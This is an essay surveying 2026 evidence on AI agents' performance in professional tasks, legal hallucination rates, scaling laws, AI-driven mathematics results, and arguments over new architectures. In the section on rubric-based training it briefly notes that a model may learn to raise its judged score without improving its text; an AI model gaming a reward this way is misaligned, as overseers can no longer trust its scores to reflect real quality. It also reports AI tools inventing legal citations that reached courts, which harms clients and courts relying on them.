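An AI judge can easily miss this kind of problem. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until it matched the human pass rate for earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human reviewers did, although it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. This is another reason to use GDPval-AA to compare models, not to estimate how good they are.

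### Tests with a fixed pass mark

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses no human judges. More than 250 professionals contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, in fields ranging from finance to manufacturing. Software usually checks the agent's work against the professional's. Many tasks also set a condition that the work must meet to score at all. For example, an agent scores zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would cause a collision, however accurate the rest of its work is.

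In June 2026, the best combination was GPT-5.5 in Codex, which fully passed 24.0% of the tasks.

| Level | Tasks | Full passes | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

Sun and colleagues describe the top level as the tasks on which most agents score 0%, and the bottom level as tasks that agents can already partly complete. If they sorted the tasks by how agents performed, the sorting itself would produce much of the steep drop to zero.

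Later models score higher. On an archived 147-task leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. On a revised 122-task version in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 45.9% and Astra 42.6%. Astra's eight-point gain is presumably due to the different tasks, so 38.2% is the fairer figure to compare with June's 24.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a much higher 59.3%, but that is the partial score.

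Spreadsheets are about as difficult. Surge AI's GDP.xlsx tests models on questions from professional workbooks, such as a company's financial model or a laboratory's results. Gemini 4 Argon scores 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 22.9%. Building a financial model is even harder for Astra, as MBABench showed.

Surge AI also gives agents 50 tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. The threshold is demanding, since an agent with an 80% chance of meeting each of twenty criteria would reach 95% in only about 7% of its attempts.

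In similar tests of finance and healthcare, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 42.5% and 48.3%. Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier, scored 23.8% and 22.0%. So a low score on one of these tests may be a poor predictor of what models can do by the end of the same year.

### Why one model gets such different scores

GPT-5.5 took three of these tests, so differences between models can't explain the gaps in its scores.

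| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert prefers its work or calls a tie | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | It passes every check | 24.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Reviewers find it at least as good as the freelancer's work | 6.3% |

Longer tasks are not consistently harder for models. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. But in the Remote Labor Index, success stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. The Center for AI Safety therefore argues that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

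A third test, APEX-Agents, makes task length look even less important. Its tasks, drawn from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take an expert about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval's. In February 2026, the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval.

The difference may come from the context each benchmark supplies. APEX-Agents puts the relevant documents in a folder full of files from unrelated projects, whereas GDPval supplies only what the task needs. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of clear instructions by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. But the Remote Labor Index also supplies only the necessary information, and it has the lowest scores of all.

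The scoring rule matters most for Agents' Last Exam. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 would score about 42% instead of 24%, still only half its GDPval score. Scoring rules can't explain much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because both compare the work with a professional's and count a tie as success. GDPval's graders may be more lenient than a paying client, but probably not enough to explain a thirteenfold difference in scores.

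File problems account for some of the failures. Among the first agents to take the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of failed projects had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, but 45.6% were of poor quality. In Agents' Last Exam, about a third of the tasks require graphical software, which agents tend to avoid by writing scripts. Yet on the tasks that agents could attempt from a command line, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.3%, almost the same share as on the whole test. Sun and colleagues traced about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge.

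The remaining factor is the choice of tasks. APEX-Agents used LLMs to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham doubt that those tasks still represent ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that reviewers can judge by looking or listening, so it consists largely of design, video and 3D work, where models are weak. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The kind of work therefore seems the most likely reason for the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results.

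The APEX-Agents data don't show how much of the result comes from harder tasks rather than from messier folders and stricter marking. Researchers could learn more by asking GDPval's experts to compare agents' work on APEX-Agents tasks with a professional's. Agents' Last Exam has a similar problem, because a second professional might not pass every check either. After all, people fully succeeded on the Word formatting test only half the time, even with complete instructions.

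### Legal drafting and invented citations

The evidence for any single profession is limited. Lawyers are one of GDPval's 44 occupations, but only five of the graded tasks are legal work, too few to show much about legal drafting in general.

Larger legal tests grade the work against a list of criteria, not against a lawyer's work. On SnorkelLegal, which covers evidence, procedure and legal authority, Gemini 4 Argon scores highest, at 46.0%. Artificial Analysis runs a test with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, using 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges grade each piece of work. Even work that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important invention such as a made-up case.

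To prevent such inventions, legal research tools find real documents and give them to the model before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that these tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court cases involving material invented by AI. It records the court, the AI tool, the type of error and any penalty. In one early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court dealt in June 2023 with a lawyer who had used ChatGPT and cited ten invented authorities.

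The number of recorded legal cases involving AI-fabricated content has risen quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put it at 129 in 2025. By the end of that year it was about 712, with about 90% of the decisions written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) lists 1,545 cases as of 4 June 2026, an increase of about five a day since late December.

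We can't turn that count into an error rate because nobody records how many filings people write with AI. The database includes only cases that led to a ruling or disciplinary action, so it misses invented citations that lawyers deleted before filing or that nobody noticed. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, warns that its sample from the database wasn't comprehensive and went out of date almost immediately. The total could also keep rising while models improve, if more people use them or judges and opposing lawyers check more carefully.

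Magesh and colleagues measured the rate of 17% to 33% on questions they chose, using tools from 2025 or earlier. If lawyers usually ask easier questions, the rate in practice will be lower. A wrong answer that cites a nonexistent case does no harm in court if the lawyer catches the error by looking up the case.

Both figures measure a failure that has little to do with complexity, because a model can invent a case even in a one-paragraph answer. Length does increase the risk. If each citation had a 1% chance of being false, a brief with 30 citations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation. But false citations are among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can look them up. A weak argument built on real cases is much harder to spot, and neither figure would include it.

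## How scaling works, and what it did in mathematics

In most of the tests on documents and professional work, newer models beat older ones by wide margins. Developers get these gains by training models on more text, rewarding them for correct answers, letting them use more computation on each answer, and building better software harnesses around them. Only some of these methods count as scaling, so whether a fix needs a new technology depends partly on which of them produced the gains.

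### Training on more text

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next token across a vast collection of text. They measure its error as a loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln(p), which is 0.69 at 50%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the average loss falls as a power law when developers add computing power. In other words, every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. Researchers often add a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove:

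L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used for training, and researchers fit A, α and E to their results. E is the unavoidable error, since even a perfect model can't reliably predict a character's surname before the author mentions it. The other term is the reducible error.

Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 for computing power. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times the compute. Some later fits that estimated E separately imply an α nearer 0.15, at which the reducible error would fall much faster as compute grows.

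| Increase in training compute | Reducible error left, α = 0.05 | Reducible error left, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 100 times | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 13% |

An 11% cut would help little if it lowered every kind of error equally. A model that gets 1% of its steps wrong can complete 69 steps without a mistake half the time, and cutting its error rate by 11% would raise the number of steps to only 77.

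But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't decide whether a task succeeds. Suppose one token in twenty is decisive, each step depends on one decisive token, and further training raises the model's probability of getting those tokens right from 90% to 99%. If the average reducible loss was 1, it falls by about half a percent. But the model makes a tenth as many mistakes on the decisive tokens, and the length of task it can complete half the time grows from about seven steps to 69.

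The power law describes only the average, so it doesn't guarantee improvement in the areas that matter for a given task. But it does explain how the curve can look almost flat while models become able to complete much longer tasks, as in METR's trend.

### Rewards for correct answers

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches it from its own attempts. The model tries the same problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version, the software weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average. If four of sixteen attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

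If all sixteen attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve sometimes, which is one reason good pretraining still matters. As the model improves, it can learn from harder problems.

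This was the new training method behind reasoning models, but running it on more problems with more computing power is scaling. Models in 2026 have usually had both the new method and more scaling, so it is hard to say how much of their improvement came from scaling alone.

### Thinking time and harnesses

A finished model can also do better if it has more time for each answer, either to write longer working or to make many separate attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of solving it at least once. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Using more computing power in this way is also scaling, although models needed reinforcement learning to make good use of long working.

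A better harness is a better tool, not scaling or a new training method. Better tools sometimes close a lot of the gap, as Codex did for GPT-5.5 on office files, though the common complaint is that they won't close it.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Research mathematics is among the most complex and specialised kinds of intellectual work, and models have improved at it very quickly. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) recalls that AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers three years earlier. By 2025 they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and by September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own.

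*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before the article appeared in early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Some of the recent solutions are by AI, and some are by people with heavy AI assistance. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

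Mentions measure fame, not difficulty, so a problem with a memorable name may rank too high. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of open problems, measures difficulty more directly, using contributors' estimates of how many mathematicians have seriously tried each one. Still, easy problems don't usually stay famous for decades, and 32 would be unusual for a half-year under any plausible ranking. Counterexamples can sometimes come from a clever search without much theory, but djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, they made up only a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

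OpenAI's 6 October release of more than 700 papers on 372 open problems gives some idea of how often its model fails. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

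A 9% success rate is remarkable on problems that specialists had failed to solve, but it would be far too low for most office work, where someone needs a particular report and can't use a different one instead.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the results from October concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition lists three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", at least one of which must hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false meets every condition. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million for 20 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100.

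In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm for 3-SAT can avoid exponential growth. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A better algorithm might have a smaller c, but none could make c shrink towards zero as n grows.

OpenAI's model found an algorithm that does exactly that. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the running time is

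2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) replaces c and tends to zero extremely slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant hidden in the O, the fraction is 1 for 2¹⁶ variables, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer could store such an input. But ETH is about how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large, so an algorithm that is faster only on inputs of this size is enough to refute it.

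Many results in computer science had the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard". For example, ETH implied that the obvious way to find k mutually connected points in a network was essentially the best possible. These results no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard, although the problems may still be hard for other reasons. The new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

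Anthropic's model refuted ETH independently. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, more text than a hundred novels. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors treats any wrong token as fatal. On that assumption, if one token in a million were wrong, a run of that length would succeed about once in a million tries. Presumably most of the tokens went on ideas that never reached the final proof. The model could make mistakes and still succeed because it could abandon a bad idea and try another, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow for.

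Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the result within days. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

### What the laboratories disclosed

OpenAI disclosed more about the thinking time behind its October results than about the system that produced them. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes an unreleased internal model and puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this much thinking would cost between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Most of them therefore didn't need an elaborate team of agents, although a single agent still has a harness.

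The average may understate the cost of the most impressive work. One paper in the release proved a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, weeks before Alpöge's full proof. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more computing power. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

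Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's account of how its model found the 3-SAT algorithm describes the model's size, design or training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time each contributed, or rule out an unannounced change to the architecture. Anthropic's account also omits how many other problems the model tried.

Even so, all the public evidence suggests that these systems are LLMs. Anthropic calls its system a Claude model, and thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI statement that an earlier set of ten results came from an internal version of Astra. Unless the laboratories are hiding something large, these results are strong evidence that a complex task doesn't by itself require a new architecture.

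### Why a proof is easier to improve than a report

A computer can check a formal proof mechanically. That lets developers reward a model for millions of proofs during training, and lets the trained model retry a problem until an attempt passes. But the check doesn't show that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this match for OpenAI's release. Szeider did check it for ETH, and found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the result with a slightly weaker running time.

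A report has no such check. Software can discard failed proofs, so 300 attempts at a proof take only computing time, but someone has to read all 300 attempts at a report. At 109 minutes each, the time a review took in GDPval, that would take about 545 hours, or more than thirteen full-time weeks. There may be a high chance that at least one of the reports is excellent, but the user has no quick way to find it.

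The same mathematical papers hint at how separate the two skills are. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow mentions complaints about how badly OpenAI's papers were written, and judges that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up. Fortnow adds that human mathematicians also write messy first versions. Still, OpenAI itself describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and although the models could solve the problem alone, Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation of the 3-SAT paper.

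Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the best-known prize in mathematics, consider the explanation more important. In September they signed a declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that LLMs can solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it required new insights, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught. AI companies can now produce the answer without that process.

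Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb, and he argues that a community can work out what an AI proof means as it did with those. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) takes a position between the two. He knows of no direct practical use for the October results but expects some if mathematicians come to understand the ideas, and he sees that as a reason to keep human understanding central.

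The disagreement is partly about what mathematics is for, which no test can settle. But the medallists' distinction matters a great deal for writing, because a report fails if its readers can't follow it, even if every statement in it is true. A correct proof, by contrast, has some value even if nobody understands it, because other proofs can rely on it.

### Training without a mechanical check

Developers can still use reinforcement learning when a computer can't check the answer. They can write a rubric, a list of specific criteria, and have an LLM judge mark whether an answer meets each one. For a medical question, the criteria might include asking about other medicines and advising urgent care for chest pain. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first two, its reward is 0.8. Gunjal and colleagues tried this on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics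 as Rewards* (2025). Models trained this way did better than those trained on a judge's single overall score.

A rubric works best when experts can say in advance what a good answer contains. They can plausibly do that for a diagnosis or a contract, but an argument may be good because of a point nobody thought to include in the rubric. The model may also learn to raise its score without improving the text, especially if the judge is as crude as the one Feng and colleagues tested.

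Results for long fiction are modest so far. In a small test by Wan and Chen, training Qwen3.5-4B with rewards from LLM judges cut its contradictions by 22%. This suggests that training can work without a mechanical check, but the gain is much smaller than those in mathematics.

Broader tests, such as GDPval, show that models also improved over the same period at work that can't be checked mechanically. In Surge AI's ranking, professional writers compare models' output, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.2 implies that it would win about 64% of comparisons between the two, if the ranking uses the usual scale for such ratings. These gains might come from skills that models learned on mathematics and code, such as planning and catching errors. But developers also trained the models on other material, and neither test can separate the effects of the two kinds of training. Some of the mathematics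 and code training may even have made the models' prose denser.

Astra is the clearest evidence that skill at mathematics doesn't automatically transfer to other work. An internal version solved ten major open problems in mathematics, yet the released GPT-6 Astra failed most of the financial-modelling tasks in MBABench and most of Surge AI's questions about professional workbooks. The two versions may differ, and both tests have strict pass marks. But a person who could do that mathematics would find most of the arithmetic in a company's financial model easy. Software can also recalculate a spreadsheet and check its totals, so a lack of mechanical checks can't fully explain the failures. Astra may have had much less practice at finding the right figures in a messy workbook and knowing what an accountant would do with them.

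## Whether a different technology is needed

Critics of LLMs have long predicted uneven results like GPT-6 Astra's, which include brilliant proofs and botched spreadsheets. Some blame the transformer architecture, while others blame how models learn or the fact that they stop learning after release. Only some of these faults would take a new architecture to fix.

### What a transformer can't compute in one pass

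A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential steps for every token, however hard the question is. Some questions need more steps than the layers can provide.

Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, from January 2025, gives the example of asking when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. A model has to identify the father, Nicolas Chopin, before it can look up his date of birth. Binghui Peng, then at Columbia University, and colleagues proved that a transformer with only one layer can't answer questions of this kind if it has fewer parameters than the number of bits needed to represent them.

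Real LLMs have scores of layers, and the team first had to assume an unproved conjecture about computation to cover models that deep. Such conjectures are less safe than they used to be, as ETH showed. In December 2024, Peng and other colleagues published a proof that doesn't depend on one. A bigger transformer can solve bigger problems of this kind, but for any given transformer, some are too large.

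Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI found similar failures in practice. In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and sixteen for four-digit ones, so if every product were equally reliable, accumulating errors would have lowered accuracy only to about 39%. Dziri's team then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It did very well on problems like those in its training data, but it was right only 2% of the time when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination the data did not include.

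A model that writes out its working can take more steps in sequence than its layers alone allow. Once it has written "Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin", those words are part of its input, and the next pass can start from them. The more it writes, the more steps it can take. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that this lets a transformer solve a wider class of problems. Ye adds that the proof covers what a model could do in principle, and that how much of this a real model achieves depends on its training.

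So the proofs apply much more closely to GPT-4 answering immediately than to a reasoning model. The Claude model that refuted ETH wrote 14 million tokens, each of which took another pass through the network. Quanta Magazine still concludes that some problems will always be beyond any given system. This is correct, but it also applies to a person with a fixed supply of paper.

The proofs are also a weak reason to replace the transformer. Quanta Magazine reports that state-space models, a rival architecture, have similar limits. Smaller changes can also help a lot. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland labelled each digit with its position in the number, and a transformer trained on 20-digit additions then got 98% of 100-digit additions right, compared with about 3% without the labels.

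### Sutskever's case against relying on scale

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to make scaling the standard approach. In a November 2025 interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why models do so well on hard tests but have much less effect on the economy. Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug. The model's fix introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, its next fix brings back the first.

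Sutskever suspects that developers choose their reinforcement-learning tasks with the published tests in mind. He compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks current models are an extreme version of the first.

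Sutskever thinks the underlying fault is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. People also learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than models need. Evolution might explain the driving, because our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for millions of years, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. It's a good argument, though he admits that human neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case part of our advantage would come from scale.

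Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research must now lead again. He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. Many people took this to mean that scaling was finished. According to The Decoder, he clarified within days that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

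Sutskever has given only hints about what that is. One is the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model that works for thousands of steps learns nothing until someone grades the final answer. With a value function, it could learn at step 1,000 that it had taken a wrong turn. That would help with long tasks, but he says it would only make training more efficient, and that a model can learn the same things more slowly without one. He declined to discuss his more fundamental ideas.

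In July 2026, Sutskever said that his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had "research that is worthy of scaling up". According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), a deal with Nvidia would give SSI about ten times as much computing power, but SSI had yet to release a notable model or paper. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the research works. Nothing Sutskever has described requires abandoning neural networks. When Patel suggested that a value function might be too hard to learn, he called that a "lack of faith in deep learning". His approach sounds more like a new training method than a new architecture, and he plans to scale it.

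Models have improved greatly since that interview, but his clarified view allows for that, so it is hard to test. Uneven improvement is better evidence for his view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged in December that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. This is only one commentator's judgment, but the pattern resembles the first student's career.

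### Ng's middle view

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts most of Sutskever's facts but draws a milder conclusion. He points out that an LLM trained on the whole public web still struggles to write in some styles that many editors could manage; people generalise much further from much less text.

Improving a model in a particular area is laborious. For a niche in finance, for example, developers collect or generate text about it, then remove poor material and duplicates. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated websites for it to practise on. Ng calls this progress piecemeal, but expects it to remain rapid because models generalise to some extent and the small gains add up. A breakthrough might make the work less laborious, but he doesn't think progress depends on one.

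The blind test of literary prose fits this view well. GPT-4o satisfied trained writers only after extra training on an author's books, and the researchers had to train a separate version for each of 30 authors. A gifted parodist, by contrast, might pick up a new style from a single novel.

### Learning on the job

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed once developers release it. It can use anything in its context window but retains none of it after the conversation ends. Patel considers this the main reason LLMs haven't replaced more office workers. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he described spending over a hundred hours building LLM tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated their work about five out of ten. A new human assistant might start no better, but would improve over six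 months of corrections.

Patel still holds this view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor".

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further and thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say next, not what will happen if it acts. Animals such as squirrels learn from the consequences of their own actions, without being shown examples of correct behaviour. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods which make good use of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often cite the essay, but Sutton expects LLMs to be beaten in the same way, because they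 depend on text that people wrote.

Patel replied that imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. A model that has never read any mathematics would almost never produce a correct proof by chance, so there would be almost nothing to reward. The results of 2026 support him. Developers started with models trained on human text, rewarded their successful attempts, and got systems that proved theorems nobody had proved before. These systems learned from experience during training, but that doesn't answer the complaint about finished models, which still learn nothing from the tasks they perform.

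Current harnesses work around the problem by keeping notes. An agent can store a client's preferences in a file and read them before each job, much as NSTAgent kept a record of its story. This works for preferences that someone can write down, such as a ban on exclamation marks, but less well for an editor's sense of when a paragraph has gone on too long. Notes can also preserve mistakes, as with the bishop whose name changed.

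Continual learning would update a model's weights during use. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested one method. A small model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for notes that led to better answers later. Without seeing the passage again, the model then answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it took in more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. This is an old problem in neural networks, called catastrophic forgetting. It would have to be much milder before a model could safely learn from months of office work.

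SSI may be working on the same thing. Sutskever told Patel that he imagines a system like an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that the company seemed to have a model that updates its weights while it reads a document, but its sources for this were unnamed experts and an unnamed researcher's post on X. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model by early the following week, but no launch seems to have followed.

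### LeCun, diffusion models and world models

LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate assumes that a model writes from left to right and can never recover from a mistake. A diffusion language model instead starts with every token of its answer blank. It predicts all the tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and blanks out the rest, then repeats this until the text is complete. It can fill in the end of a paragraph before the beginning, and some versions can also replace tokens they had already kept.

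This seems to suit writing, since writers often know their ending first. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large Language Diffusion Models* that LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well on many standard tests as an ordinary LLM of the same size. It also beat GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem, which is hard for a model trained to predict what comes next. Mercury Coder, a commercial diffusion model from the same year, generated over 1,000 tokens per second. These early results are little evidence of how well diffusion models would write a 50-page report. LLaDA's network is still a transformer, although it generates text differently.

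LeCun favours world models, which predict the state of the world after a given action so that a system can compare plans before acting. He argues that text describes too little of the world to teach this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two megabytes per second through the eyes. That is about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train the largest LLMs. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models.

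His design predicts an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel, so it doesn't have to guess how each leaf on a tree will move. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) uses this approach. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it to plan their movements picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

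The most impressive result on a long task comes from a different kind of world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned the computer game Minecraft from recordings and then practised inside its own predictions of the game. It found diamonds, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the real game, but it succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

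LLMs may also form something like a world model from text. Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2023). They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to fit the new board. Othello is much simpler than the real world, and an LLM's model of a real kitchen, for example, may be much poorer.

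I doubt that models need better knowledge of the physical world to write good documents. That knowledge would matter a great deal for a robot, and it might stop a model from having a character walk from Paris to Rome in an afternoon. But it wouldn't stop the model from changing a doctor's birth year, miscopying a ledger or writing a dull paragraph.

### Marcus on diminishing returns and hybrid systems

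In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared successive models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores rose sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but GPT-4 Turbo, released thirteen months later, was only slightly better. Scores near 100% can't rise much further, so Marcus also looked at Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which models were still far below good human players, and found the same pattern. Five to seven models had caught up with GPT-4, but none was clearly ahead, and all still made things up.

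Marcus called this tentative evidence, and it was reasonable at the time. Five months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Between November 2024 and March 2026, its models' scores on DELEGATE-52 rose almost fivefold. Marcus was therefore wrong if he meant that LLMs would stop improving, but he had a point if he meant that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was much more expensive than GPT-4 but scored only slightly better on most tests. His complaint about invented facts also still holds, since courts keep receiving fake citations.

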